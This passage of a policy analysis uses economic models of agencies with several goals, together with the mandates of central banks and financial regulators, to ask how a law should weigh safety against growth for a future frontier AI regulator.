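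The lower objective affects the choice only if the law sets a sufficient level of the higher one, which for safety is an acceptable level of risk. If that level is 1 in 10,000, only B and C pass, and the regulator picks B because its benefits are higher. If it is 3 in 10,000, the regulator picks A, and if it is 0.5 in 10,000, it picks C. No rule meets a level stricter than that, so the law would also have to specify whether the regulator should then ban the models. The Bank of England can work with ranked objectives because the 2 per cent inflation target defines price stability. Tucker's precept on ranking therefore depends on his demand for a specific standard.

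*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) gives examples of rankings that lack such a level. Congress appears to have put conservation ahead of visitors' enjoyment in the national parks, but the Park Service still has to decide how much tourist development is too much. In wildlife refuges, the law allows recreation only if it is "compatible", meaning that it will not materially interfere with the refuge's purposes, and leaves that decision to the director's professional judgement.

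An acceptable risk level is easier to legislate than a price on risk, but it gives a regulator no reason to reduce risk below that level. Suppose that improved testing tools raise the benefits of rule C from $10bn to $38bn. Moving from B to C now costs $2bn and reduces the risk by half of 1 in 10,000, which is $4bn for each 1 in 10,000. Anybody who thought that moving from A to B was worth $10bn for each 1 in 10,000 should gladly accept that. A regulator with a price would switch to C, but one with a fixed level of 1 in 10,000 would stay with B, which still meets the level and has $2bn more in benefits. Politicians would need to revise the level as the technology changed, which could be often for frontier AI.

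### Why effort moves to the measured task

Weighting the objectives perfectly in the statute would not be enough either, because officials have to carry it out and legislators can't see how hard they try. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem for an employer and a worker with several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to those measures. The worker dislikes risk, so a bonus that depends partly on luck is costly to offer. In the main version of the model, effort is interchangeable between tasks, meaning that the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. The worker will also do a certain amount without any bonus, because some work is pleasant.

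Their opening example is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' scores in basic skills. The teachers then have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A bonus motivates people to work, but it also shifts their attention toward what it rewards, and the harm from that shift can outweigh the benefit of the added motivation.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model a building contractor whose customer can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the care taken. The job is worthless without care, and any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's effort away from it. They prove that the best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The contractor then has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the time as the customer asks.

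When the tasks are only partial substitutes, the best bonus depends on *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂). *B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and the ratio in brackets is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If measured work displaces enough unmeasured work, the expression is negative and the employer should discourage the measured task. If the tasks are complements, so that doing one makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger.

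An AI regulator with two objectives has a similar problem. Ministers can count approvals, days taken to reach a decision and investment in the industry. A fall in catastrophic risk is much harder to see, since even under rule A there is about a 97 per cent chance of a century without a catastrophe. If ministers praise and fund the regulator for speed, its staff will tend to shift from examining models to clearing the queue of applications. The opposite bias could develop after a serious accident, when the public might notice every further incident and never hear about the useful products that the regulator had delayed.

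One remedy that follows from the model is to separate the tasks. If two workers are to put in different amounts of effort, the employer should give the easily monitored tasks, with strong incentives, to the one who works more, and the rest to the other. This supports having separate agencies for growth and safety. But Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that some tasks can't be separated, such as the speed and quality of the same piece of work. The speed and thoroughness of an AI model review look very similar.

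The other remedy is to restrict what the worker may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to performance that is hard to measure. By analogy, a legislature that can't measure safety could forbid the regulator to do promotional work. Tucker draws on their reasoning in his rules for agencies with several missions. He would combine missions only if they are closely linked and likely to produce better results together. Each mission would then have its own statutory committee, and most members would sit on only one, so that the most prominent mission doesn't take over.

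### Why broad missions weaken accountability

Few officials receive large bonuses, but most care about their careers. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) builds a model around this motive. In the set-up used in the companion Part I, an official chooses how much effort to make, which outsiders can't observe. Outsiders use the results to estimate the official's talent, and reward the official accordingly. Officials therefore work hard to look talented.

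Adding tasks can weaken this motive. Suppose that results depend on effort, talent and luck, and that talent and luck vary equally. Outsiders who see one result that is better than expected should attribute half of the surprise to talent. If they see two results that depend on the same talent but on separate luck, a surprise in either one should move their estimate of talent by only a third of the surprise. Extra effort on either task therefore does less for the official's reputation. Tirole uses the phrase "grasp all, lose all" to summarise the general finding that giving an agency more tasks typically reduces its total effort.

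Dewatripont and colleagues find that the problem is worse when missions are fuzzy, meaning that outsiders don't know which mission the agency is really pursuing. A regulator can defend rule A against complaints about risk by pointing to $60bn of benefits, or defend rule C against complaints about lost growth by pointing to the low risk. So legislators can't easily tell a regulator that is bad at its job from one with different priorities. Their model predicts that agencies with several missions will receive less autonomy, which fits Tucker's view that only a body with a clear objective should have much independence.

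Officials may not settle on a sensible balance on their own. Tirole pointed out in a 1993 paper that rational officials could follow any of several missions, that officials in the same agency may follow different ones, and that a balanced mission may not help their careers. He later warned of "mission substitution", in which an agency given a new duty but no new money neglects its old one, especially if politicians who influence its leaders' careers care more about the new duty.

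Tirole also accepts that narrow missions have a weakness, because unforeseen events may justify an agency in going beyond its mission. He thinks central banks were right to improvise in a banking or sovereign debt crisis when politicians were deadlocked. AI will presumably produce surprises too, but legislators can already see the conflict between safety and growth.

### How a public regulator differs from the models

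Politicians reward and punish agencies with tools much cruder than a bonus. In the United States, Biber points out, Congress can hold unpleasant hearings, cut an agency's budget or change its jurisdiction, and the president can block its policies or remove political appointees. Using these tools takes up politicians' time, which delegation was partly meant to save. Regulators may therefore feel less pressure to favour the measured task than employees paid by results, though career concerns still create some.

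A regulator also answers to many people. Voters' preferences differ and change, as Tirole observes, whereas a company's owners mostly want the same thing. There is often no comparable agency to judge the regulator against. Officials may also care about safety for its own sake, which makes them less sensitive to rewards than the models assume.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows how much each task is worth and only has to get the worker to act accordingly. A legislature that hasn't decided between rules A, B and C has no such valuation. Better incentives can't fix that, because nobody has decided which rule the incentives should encourage.

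### Biber's argument about agencies with several goals

Biber, a law professor, applies the multitask model to American federal agencies, nearly all of which have several goals. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to make sure that new drugs are safe and effective and also review them promptly. He predicts that agencies will systematically do badly on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with easier-to-measure ones.

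As long as Congress can't be sure that the agency's officials share its goals, it has to judge them by what it can measure, which causes the distortion. This happens even if the officials want exactly what Congress wants and are neither lazy nor under the industry's influence.

Biber doubts that most agencies will solve the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal, though in principle they could. Some goals are too subjective or technically difficult to measure, and an agency's history and its staff's professional training often bias it towards the goal it already pursues. His main case study is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber production ahead of its other duties.

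He considers several remedies, all of which have costs:

- Congress can take the decision back, but it has limited time.
- It can split the agency, but the goals may be too closely connected.
- It can try to change the agency's culture, but staff may resist.
- It can let another agency comment on decisions, which is cheap but easy to ignore.
- It can give another agency a veto, which is more effective but can lead to a lot of litigation.

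*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* similarly warns that ranking goals or separating missions can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination.

The veto is probably the most relevant remedy for frontier AI, because it would let a ministry promote the industry while a separate safety body blocked dangerous decisions. Biber's example is the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to ensure that their actions don't drive endangered species to extinction. Preventing extinction is the minimum standard for that veto, and an AI safety body would need a minimum standard too. If the law didn't set an acceptable level of risk, the body's officials would have to choose between rules A, B and C themselves.

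## Central banks with two goals and central banks with ranked goals

Several rich countries run similar monetary policies under differently worded laws, so comparing their central banks shows what officials do when a law gives them two goals without saying how to weigh them. The two goals have equal standing in the United States, while one ranks above the other in Britain and the euro area. New Zealand tried two equal goals and then went back to one.

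### Four laws compared

Since 1977, US law has required the Federal Reserve to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" (*Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*, on the Federal Reserve's website). Although the law lists three goals, it is known as a dual mandate, meaning two objectives of equal legal standing. The Federal Reserve explains in *Monetary Policy*, a guide for the public, that moderate interest rates tend to follow when a country has the other two. The law doesn't rank or weight the goals, or set a numerical target for any of them.

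Congress debated more specific and ambitious proposals before passing the looser wording. According to a history by the Richmond Fed (2011), Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted the law to contain explicit employment goals, with the government providing jobs if the country missed them. He also wanted the president to have a larger role in monetary policy.

The Bank of England's objectives rank price stability above support for the government's economic policy. Under Part II of the Bank of England Act, the Treasury defines price stability and may also specify what that policy "is to be taken to be", so an elected minister can define both objectives. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, found that the wording had proved "remarkably resilient" over 25 years, although they were writing on the Bank's own staff blog.

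The European Central Bank (ECB) has ranked goals like the Bank of England's, but it also chose its own target. *Article 127* of the European Union's treaty (2016 text) makes price stability the "primary objective" of the ECB and the national central banks that work with it. As a secondary objective, they must support the Union's general economic policies "without prejudice" to price stability, meaning only as far as that goal allows. According to *Monetary policy objectives*, a page by the OeNB, Austria's central bank, the ECB and the euro area's national banks define price stability themselves, as inflation of 2 per cent over the medium term.

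New Zealand's Reserve Bank had price stability as its only monetary objective for nearly 30 years. A Labour government then added a second, "supporting maximum sustainable employment". Ministers date the change to 2018, but an official analysis by the New Zealand government (2023) dates it to 2019. The bank's monetary policy committee had to make policy consistent with both objectives, according to the explanatory note to the New Zealand Parliament's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Bill*. The committee's instructions gave no figure for employment. The committee had to consider "a broad range of labour market indicators" and form its own view, according to Indian Newslink's *Reserve Bank remit change triggers realignment of goals* (2023).

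The National and ACT parties campaigned against the dual mandate in 2023 and won. Their government argued, in a statement carried by Inside Government, that having "no hierarchy of objectives" made a future policy error more likely. The statement also called employment a "secondary objective", although the law had not ranked it second. RNZ (2023) reported that Parliament passed the repeal the day after it began debating it, and that opposition parties called the repeal pointless and a backwards step. The inflation target stayed at 1 to 3 per cent, with a focus on 2 per cent. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Remit Amended*, the bank's chair, Neil Quigley, said the change was consistent with the bank's past advice.

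| Central bank | Objectives | Relation between them | Who sets the inflation target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Maximum employment, stable prices, moderate long-term interest rates | Equal | The Fed |
| Bank of England | Price stability; support for government economic policy | Ranked | Treasury |
| European Central Bank | Price stability; support for general economic policies in the EU | Ranked | The ECB and national central banks |
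| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, before the 2023 repeal | Price stability; maximum sustainable employment | Equal | Finance minister |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, since the repeal | Price stability | Single | Finance minister |

New Zealand's politicians settled the trade-off themselves, after an election in which voters had heard the argument. That is roughly what Tucker asks of legislators. But the mandate changed twice in about five years, the second time after two days of debate, so neither version can have been a very firm commitment.

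### A formula for two goals

Economists usually write the problem of a central bank with two goals as a loss function, which adds up how far the economy is from each goal:

Loss = (inflation − target)² + λ × (employment gap)²

The employment gap is the distance between actual employment and the most that the economy can sustain. Economists often measure it with the unemployment rate. Squaring makes misses in either direction add to the loss and gives large misses extra weight, so inflation 2 points from its target adds four times as much as inflation 1 point away. λ (lambda) is the weight on employment. If λ is 0, only inflation counts. If λ is 1, a point of excess unemployment adds as much to the loss as a point of excess inflation. The bank tries to keep the loss as low as possible over the coming years.

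The weight given to each goal can decide whether a central bank cuts interest rates. In an invented example, a bank has an inflation target of 2 per cent and thinks that the lowest sustainable rate of unemployment is 4 per cent. If it cuts rates, it expects inflation of 2.6 per cent and unemployment of 4.2 per cent. If it holds them, it expects inflation of 2.4 per cent and unemployment of 4.6 per cent. Its loss is the squared inflation gap plus λ times the squared unemployment gap, which is 0.36 + 0.04λ for cutting and 0.16 + 0.36λ for holding. Cutting is better if λ is above 0.625. An official who weights the two goals equally (λ = 1) would cut, and one who gives employment half the weight of inflation (λ = 0.5) would hold.

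The inflation target and the sustainable unemployment rate can also determine which decision is better. With an inflation target of 3 per cent, cutting is better whatever λ is. With a target of 2 per cent and sustainable unemployment of 4.4 per cent, both decisions miss the employment goal by 0.2 points, so holding is always better because inflation is lower. The American statute doesn't fix λ or the inflation target, and it sets maximum employment as a goal without giving a way to calculate it. Two Fed officials could therefore make opposite decisions from the same forecast while both obeying the law.

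### How the Fed supplied the missing numbers

The Fed worked under this wording for more than thirty years without a formal numerical goal. It published its first on 25 January 2012, according to its *Timelines of Policy Actions and Communications*. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, judged that inflation of 2 per cent was most consistent with the mandate from Congress. It set no figure for employment, because maximum employment isn't directly measurable and changes for reasons that have little to do with interest rates.

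The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2012) promised a "balanced approach" for times when the goals conflict. The Committee would consider how far the economy was from each goal and how long each gap would take to close. Both are inputs to the loss function, but the statement gives no value for λ.

In 2020 the Committee changed two parts of the formula (Federal Reserve, 2020). It would now respond to "shortfalls" of employment from the maximum instead of "deviations" in either direction. It would also aim for inflation that averaged 2 per cent over time, which meant aiming moderately above 2 per cent after a long period below it.

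The first change could alter a decision even if the forecast stayed the same. In the example where sustainable unemployment is 4.4 per cent, the Committee would hold rates at any λ under the old wording, which counted deviations. If it counted only shortfalls, unemployment of 4.2 per cent would no longer be a miss, and cutting would be better for any λ above 5, which is a very high weight.

The Committee's reasons for the changes came from the decade before. Powell (2025), the Fed's chair during both reviews, recalled in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* that the Fed's interest rate had been stuck near zero for seven years after the financial crisis. Officials feared that even a mild downturn would put it there again, with inflation too low and no room to cut. Instead, the end of the pandemic brought the highest inflation in 40 years, which made the plan for a moderate overshoot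 irrelevant, and the Fed raised its rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months.

In August 2025 the Committee dropped both the average target and the word "shortfalls". Powell said some people had misread "shortfalls" as a promise never to act early against a tight labour market. In the revised statement, the Committee accepts that employment may sometimes run above estimates of its maximum "without necessarily creating risks to price stability." Employ America (2025), an advocacy group, had argued for keeping the 2020 employment language, which it said had helped produce the rapid recovery from that year's recession.

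The vote for the new text was unanimous. The 2 per cent goal "was not a focus of the review", according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement* (2025). The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), the version in force, keeps the balanced approach and still doesn't specify how much weight each goal gets.

Congress didn't amend the 1977 goals during this process. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the Fed has a good deal of goal independence, although the law formally sets its goals. Defenders can point out that it used this freedom openly. It published each statement, held public events and a research conference before the 2025 revision, and intends to review its strategy roughly every five years. Congress could overrule it by passing a law. But the same officials wrote the standard, missed it and then revised it.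 That would be a more serious problem in a field where the public finds failure harder to recognise than high inflation.

### The split vote of December 2025

The two goals conflicted in 2025, when new tariffs were raising prices while the job market weakened. A higher interest rate would have helped with inflation, but a lower one would have helped with jobs. When the Committee met on 9 and 10 December, the latest official figures, for September, showed unemployment at 4.4 per cent and rising gradually, and inflation at 2.8 per cent. Inflation had been above the 2 per cent goal for more than four years.

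The Committee voted 9 to 3 to cut its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.5 to 3.75 per cent. Of the three dissenters, Stephen Miran wanted a cut of half a point, while Austan Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid wanted no cut. It was the second meeting in a row with a three-way split (Central Banking, *Fed cuts by 25bp amid another three-way split on FOMC*, 2025).

The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025) give the reasons for and against cutting interest rates. Officials who favoured a cut generally thought that the danger to jobs had grown in recent months and that the danger of higher inflation had shrunk or barely changed. Many of them doubted that tariffs would keep pushing prices up for long. Those who preferred to hold worried that progress on inflation had stalled. Several officials warned that people might take a further cut as a sign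 that the Fed was less committed to its 2 per cent inflation target. A few who supported the cut called the decision finely balanced.

Outsiders could see how each official voted, but it was harder to see why the officials differed. An official who votes to hold may have a low λ, may expect more inflation than colleagues do, or may think employment is already near its maximum. The last seems to explain part of Schmid's vote. He considered the labour market "largely in balance", according to The Bond Buyer's *Fed's Goolsbee, Schmid lay out case for interest rate pause* (2025), and he and Goolsbee were also concerned about the lack of official data. The first reason is a political judgement about which goal matters more, while the other two are technical judgements about facts. Because the Committee publishes no λ, nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of judgement.

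By autumn 2026 inflation was the bigger problem. The Fed raised its rate in September and held it at 3.75 to 4 per cent on 28 October, with two dissenters wanting another rise, according to Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*. This was the same rate as before the December cut. Consumer price inflation, which differs slightly from the Fed's preferred measure, was 3.7 per cent, according to a trader quoted in Khaleej Times' *Fed holds interest rates steady, signals inflation fight not over* (2026).

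This doesn't show that the December cut was a mistake, because energy prices had risen due to the war in Iran, which the Committee could hardly have taken into account. Even with good statistics and ten months of hindsight, it is difficult to say whether the majority or the dissenters were right.

### Choices that remain under a ranking

A strict ranking would remove λ from the formula, and the bank would use employment only to break ties. The ECB's ranking is looser because its definition of price stability applies "over the medium term". If a bank may take either two or three years to bring inflation down, it can choose three to protect jobs, and it then acts as though λ were above zero.

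Critics of the ECB's mandate also object that the secondary objective leaves political choices to the bank. The aims it refers to include balanced growth, a competitive economy, full employment and social progress, and the treaty doesn't rank them. Suppose the ECB is buying company bonds to bring inflation up to 2 per cent. It could buy the bonds of all large firms in proportion to their size or favour firms with low emissions. Both programmes would have the same effect on prices, so the primary objective gives no reason to prefer either. Favouring cleaner firms would help the environment but raise borrowing costs for a steelmaker whose workers might lose their jobs. Buying in proportion to size is also a political choice, since it gives more help to the firms that already borrow the most.

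The reply is that the ECB has to "support" existing economic policies, so elected governments and the Union's institutions make the policy and the bank only assists. If the Union has adopted a law to cut emissions, a bond programme that favours cleaner firms follows a decision that politicians have already made. The bank must also give this support "without prejudice" to price stability, so it cannot endanger price stability to help the environment or jobs.

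This reply works well when the Union's policies are compatible. When they conflict, as in the steelmaker's case, the ECB still has to decide which policy to support and how strongly. This is less of a problem in Britain, where the Treasury can tell the Bank of England what the government's economic policy is. Article 127 has no such provision, and the euro area has no single finance ministry to do this. The ECB's choices are smaller than the Fed's choice between inflation and jobs, since the ECB reaches them only after it has provided for price stability. But a secondary objective can be just as vague as a primary one.

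### Whether the wording changes the results

The U.S. House Financial Services Committee has approved the *Price Stability Act of 2026*, which would remove the Fed's employment goal. Its sponsor, French Hill, argues in the committee's *Chairman Hill Reintroduces Bill to Focus Federal Reserve Solely on Curbing Inflation* that the Fed has been "stretched between competing objectives". The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026), a briefing for legislators, examined whether a single goal would produce different results by comparing the United States with three economies where price stability is the main goal.

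| Average annual inflation | 2000–2020 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Eurozone | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Japan | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Switzerland | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Until 2020 American inflation averaged almost exactly 2 per cent. Japan and Switzerland had lower inflation, but both went through years of falling prices, which they had not wanted. After 2020 inflation rose everywhere, and the American and eurozone averages stayed close. Unemployment shows no clear pattern either. Since 2000 it has been lower in Japan and Switzerland than in the United States, and higher in the eurozone.

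The comparison is weak evidence. It covers only four economies, which differ in much more than the wording of their mandates, and averages over several years can hide large misses above and below target. It also doesn't adjust for wars, banking crises or government spending. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that no one can know what the Fed would have done with one goal. New Zealand should be a better test because it added a second goal and later removed it, but its years with two goals included the pandemic.

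The Fed's dual mandate may not be why it responded slowly to inflation in 2021. It didn't raise rates until March 2022, when inflation was around 7 per cent. But unemployment had been below 5 per cent since September 2021, so concern for jobs can't easily explain the last months of delay. The Congressional Research Service blames a bad forecast. In June 2021 the Fed's leaders projected inflation between 1.6 and 2.5 per cent for 2022, and it was 6.6 per cent. A bank with a single goal and the same forecast could have waited just as long.

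Theory also gives reasons to expect banks with either mandate to behave similarly. In an ordinary recession, unemployment is too high and inflation is usually too low, so cutting rates helps with both, as raising rates does in a boom. A bank that cared only about inflation would still watch employment, because a tight labour market can push up prices. The mandates call for different decisions mainly when inflation and unemployment are both too high.

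A single goal makes a central bank easier to judge, since legislators can ask whether it hit the inflation target and, if not, why not.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The Fed's history suggests that if a legislature told an AI body to pursue safety and national leadership without ranking them, officials would eventually write the missing standard themselves, probably in good faith, and would revise it when events went against them. Drafters who want to prevent this could copy the British law, in which a minister defines both the higher and the lower objective.

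The finding that single and dual mandates perform alike applies much less well to AI regulation. It depends on the two goals usually requiring the same decision, as they do in a recession. An AI regulator at the efficient limit can advance one goal only by giving up some of the other, so the wording of its mandate would matter in far more of its decisions than it does for a central bank.

Central banks also have regular figures for both goals, mostly from statistical agencies that don't set interest rates, whereas no agency publishes a monthly figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe. The economic figures can be wrong or late. Powell noted that revisions had removed 258,000 jobs from the American figures for May and June 2025, and the December vote went ahead without recent official data. But the revised figures were published, and critics could use them.

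Mistakes in monetary policy can also be reversed. The Fed responded to its 2021 error by raising rates quickly, and inflation fell a long way, although households had already paid the higher prices. The Fed also undid its December 2025 cut within ten months. If an AI regulator approves a model that anyone can download, and the model turns out to help people make biological weapons, withdrawing the approval won't delete the copies people already have.

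Wrongly delaying a safe model is usually easier to put right than wrongly approving a dangerous one, since the regulator can approve the safe model later. This gives AI regulators a reason to rank safety first that central banks don't have. It also makes the squared formula a poor guide for AI, because the formula treats a miss in either direction as equally bad. But the reason is weaker when delay does harm that can't be undone. A patient may die while a useful medical model waits for approval, and a country that loses its lead during a delay may not get it back.

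## Financial regulators with several objectives

Financial regulators resemble a future AI regulator more than central banks do, because they write rules for companies, decide which ones may operate and punish breaches. The main American market regulator has three aims of equal standing. Britain's two main financial regulators have had growth as a secondary objective since 2023. Recent bank rules show how that objective affects their decisions.

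### The three aims of the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees American stock markets and the companies that sell shares on them. Its mission is to protect investors, keep markets fair, orderly and efficient, and make it easier for companies to raise money ("capital formation"). These aims often support each other, since people buy shares more readily when they trust a company's accounts. They conflict when a rule that would help investors costs companies so much that they stay off the stock market.

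The law does little to resolve this conflict. Since 1996, the SEC has had to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation "in addition to the protection of investors" when it judges whether a rule is in the public interest. The SEC only has to consider these factors, but American judges have sometimes enforced that duty strictly. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, because the SEC had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects.

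The SEC's climate disclosure rule shows how far a regulator's emphasis can move while its mission stays the same. In March 2024, under Gary Gensler, a chair appointed by President Biden, the commission voted 3 to 2 to make listed companies report the risks climate change posed to their business. Some larger companies would also have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The majority argued that investors needed comparable information, while the two Republican commissioners objected to the cost. The SEC suspended the rule the following month while opponents challenged it in court. Gensler left when President Trump returned to office, and in March 2025 the commission voted to stop defending the rule. The acting chair, Mark Uyeda, called it "costly and unnecessarily intrusive".

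The SEC's mission could justify either vote, since the rule gave investors information but also made it more expensive to be a listed company. A change in how the SEC weighed its objectives doesn't fully explain the case, though, because opponents also argued that Congress had never given the SEC authority over climate reporting. Someone could hold that view and still care a great deal about investors.

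In 2018, Tucker used the SEC as an example of the same problem. The first Trump administration had appointed a chair who planned to shift the emphasis to capital formation in the hope of reinvigorating the economy. If a mandate permits several quite different policies, the commissioners have to choose one, so the president can change the policy through appointments, without asking Congress to change the law. Money and Banking adds that the commissioners are openly partisan and that, by informal convention, the chair resigns when a new administration arrives. Tucker says that under a precise objective, "personnel is NOT policy".

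Some voters would reasonably say that they elected a president to get different policies. Tucker partly accepts this for the SEC, which he doesn't class as fully independent. But he thinks this position has become harder to defend since the financial crisis, which gave market regulators a bigger role in keeping the financial system stable. He argues that in this role they need as much independence as a central bank and equally tight constraints.

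### What the FCA has to achieve

Tucker does class Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) as fully independent, so by his principles its objectives should be clearer than the SEC's. The FCA regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Section 1B of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives it a strategic objective, which is to ensure that markets "function well", and three operational objectives:

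1. Secure an appropriate degree of protection for consumers.
2. Protect and enhance the integrity of the financial system.
3. Promote effective competition in the interests of consumers.

When the FCA makes rules, it must, so far as is reasonably possible, act compatibly with its strategic objective and advance "one or more" of its operational objectives. It could therefore satisfy this duty with a rule that helps competition but does nothing for consumer protection.

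Tucker objects that the law sets no standard for the operational objectives and no weights for trading them off. He is right about the standard, because officials decide what degree of protection is "appropriate", and right that consumer protection and integrity have equal standing. But the Act ranks competition slightly lower, because the FCA has to promote it only as far as this is compatible with advancing one of the other two.

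Suppose a lender wants to offer a cheap new loan that a tenth of borrowers will probably misunderstand. Competition is a reason to allow it, and consumer protection is a reason to restrict it. The Act specifies which reason should usually prevail, but not whether a tenth of borrowers misunderstanding the loan is too many.

### How growth became a secondary objective

In 2012 Parliament decided to split financial regulation between two bodies, one responsible for firms' conduct and the other for their soundness. The second, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), is part of the Bank of England and makes sure that banks and insurers can survive losses. Tucker recommends roughly this arrangement for agencies with several missions. In 2023 Parliament gave both regulators the additional aim of supporting the international competitiveness of the British economy, particularly its financial sector,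 and its growth in the medium to long term.

Parliament had debated how high this aim should rank. In 2022 the House of Commons Treasury Committee opposed making competitiveness a primary objective but supported a secondary objective for long-term growth, according to WiredGov's *Treasury Committee publishes Government and regulator responses*. The committee also warned against weakening regulatory standards. The resulting duties have three levels.

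| | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Main objectives | Markets that function well; consumer protection; integrity; competition | Safety and soundness of firms; protection of insurance policyholders |
| Secondary objectives | Competitiveness and growth | Competition; competitiveness and growth |
| Must have regard to | Regulatory principles; reducing financial crime | Regulatory principles |

The lowest level consists of have-regard duties, which require a regulator to consider something but not to achieve it. Regulators must consider the regulatory principles, which include using resources efficiently and keeping burdens on firms proportionate to the benefits. They must also consider the recommendations about government economic policy in the remit letters that the Treasury sends them. The letters that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, sent in November 2024 emphasised growth.

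Section 2H of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* sets out the secondary objectives of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which form the middle level of its duties. When the PRA acts in a way that advances its main objectives, it must also advance the secondary ones "so far as reasonably possible". It must pursue one of these, competitiveness and growth, "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", so it can't attract business by ignoring standards that other countries follow.

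The hypothetical AI rules discussed earlier show how much discretion this formula leaves to officials. If the present rules leave an annual risk of catastrophe of 4 in 10,000, then rule A (3 in 10,000), rule B (1 in 10,000) and rule C (0.5 in 10,000) all advance safety. An official who cared most about growth could choose A, which has the highest benefits, while a cautious official could choose C and argue that no more growth was reasonably possible. The formula would clearly exclude a rule that raised the risk to 5 in 10,000, whatever it did for the economy, but only if the present rules are the baseline, and the Act doesn't specify a baseline.

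For the FCA, the duty covers only rules, codes, general guidance and general policy, not decisions about a particular firm. An AI regulator under the same law would have to consider growth when writing its testing standards, but not when deciding whether to block a dangerous model. This limit seems sensible, since developers will lobby hardest over decisions about their own models.

### The Basel 3.1 capital rules

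Banks fund their loans partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. International standards require a bank to multiply each loan by a risk weight and hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of the total. A £100 loan with a risk weight of 100 per cent needs £8 of capital, while one with a weight of 65 per cent needs £5.20. Lower weights make lending cheaper for the bank but leave less capital to cover losses.

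Basel 3.1 is the British name for the latest revision of these standards, which an international committee of central banks and supervisors completed in 2017. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) contains the final British rules and explains how they fit the PRA's objectives. The rules advance safety and soundness by correcting faults that the financial crisis revealed, such as capital requirements that were too low in some areas. The Basel committee had also found a "worrying degree of variability" in the risk weights that banks calculated themselves. A new minimum, the output floor, limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirements by using its own models.

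In January 2025 the PRA, after consulting the Treasury, delayed the Basel 3.1 rules by a year, to 1 January 2027. It cited uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards, as well as competitiveness and growth. *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*, published by ORX, a trade association for risk managers, traces the uncertainty to the United States.

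The new secondary objective did not legally apply to this decision, because transitional regulations had excluded the Basel rules from it. The PRA only had to have regard to competitiveness and growth, the weakest of the three kinds of duty, and it reports that it "strongly considered" them. In this case the have-regard duty seems to have had much the same effect as a secondary objective would have had.

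The delay is hard to reconcile with a strict ranking. If the rules make banks safer, as the PRA believes, postponing them leaves banks less safe for a year, and neither of the PRA's reasons is obviously about safety. A strict ranking would allow the delay only if banks were already safe enough, which again requires defining a sufficient level of safety. The PRA could have made a decent argument that banks were safe enough. It had estimated in 2024 that the whole package would raise the largest banks' main capital requirements by less than 1 per cent, so a year's delay probably made them only slightly less safe.

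The Treasury also had to be involved for a legal reason, because the old requirements were in legislation that it had to revoke before the new rules could replace them. The PRA therefore could not have settled the date alone. If the delay was a mistake, it would be hard to decide which of the two to blame.

The ranking of the PRA's objectives fits the content of the rules better than their timing. For example, the Basel standard generally gives loans to companies without a credit rating a risk weight of 100 per cent. The PRA lets a bank use 65 per cent for companies it judges to be investment grade, meaning fairly unlikely to default, if it uses 135 per cent for the rest. A bank that lends equally to both groups needs the same capital as under the Basel weight, because the average of 65 and 135 is 100. A bank that lends mostly to safer companies needs less. This helps competitiveness and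 ties capital more closely to risk, so the PRA can plausibly claim to advance both aims.

A change to the capital that banks need for small-business and infrastructure loans is harder to defend on safety grounds. The PRA had planned to remove a discount on this capital, but after hearing from firms it added adjustments to prevent an overall increase in requirements. It says the adjustments give firms the stability and certainty to keep lending to important parts of the economy, which is a respectable but mainly economic reason.

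The Basel standards may have constrained the PRA more than the order of its objectives did. They run to hundreds of pages of specific requirements, and foreign regulators can see when a country departs from them. Baroness Noakes, Baroness Neville-Rolfe and Lord Vaux of Harrowden want to loosen this constraint. Their amendment to a new financial services bill, published by the UK Parliament in 2026, would replace "aligning with" international standards with "consideration of" them.

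Frontier AI has no comparably detailed standard that most major countries have agreed to follow. A legislature that copied the British clause into an AI law would get the growth objective without the international standards that restrain it most in finance.

### Measuring growth

Both regulators have to report on how they have pursued the new objective. Among other figures, they publish how quickly they decide applications from firms and managers. Speed is easy to measure, and slow decisions put firms off. But the objective is medium- to long-term growth, and a regulator could meet every deadline while its rules held the economy back.

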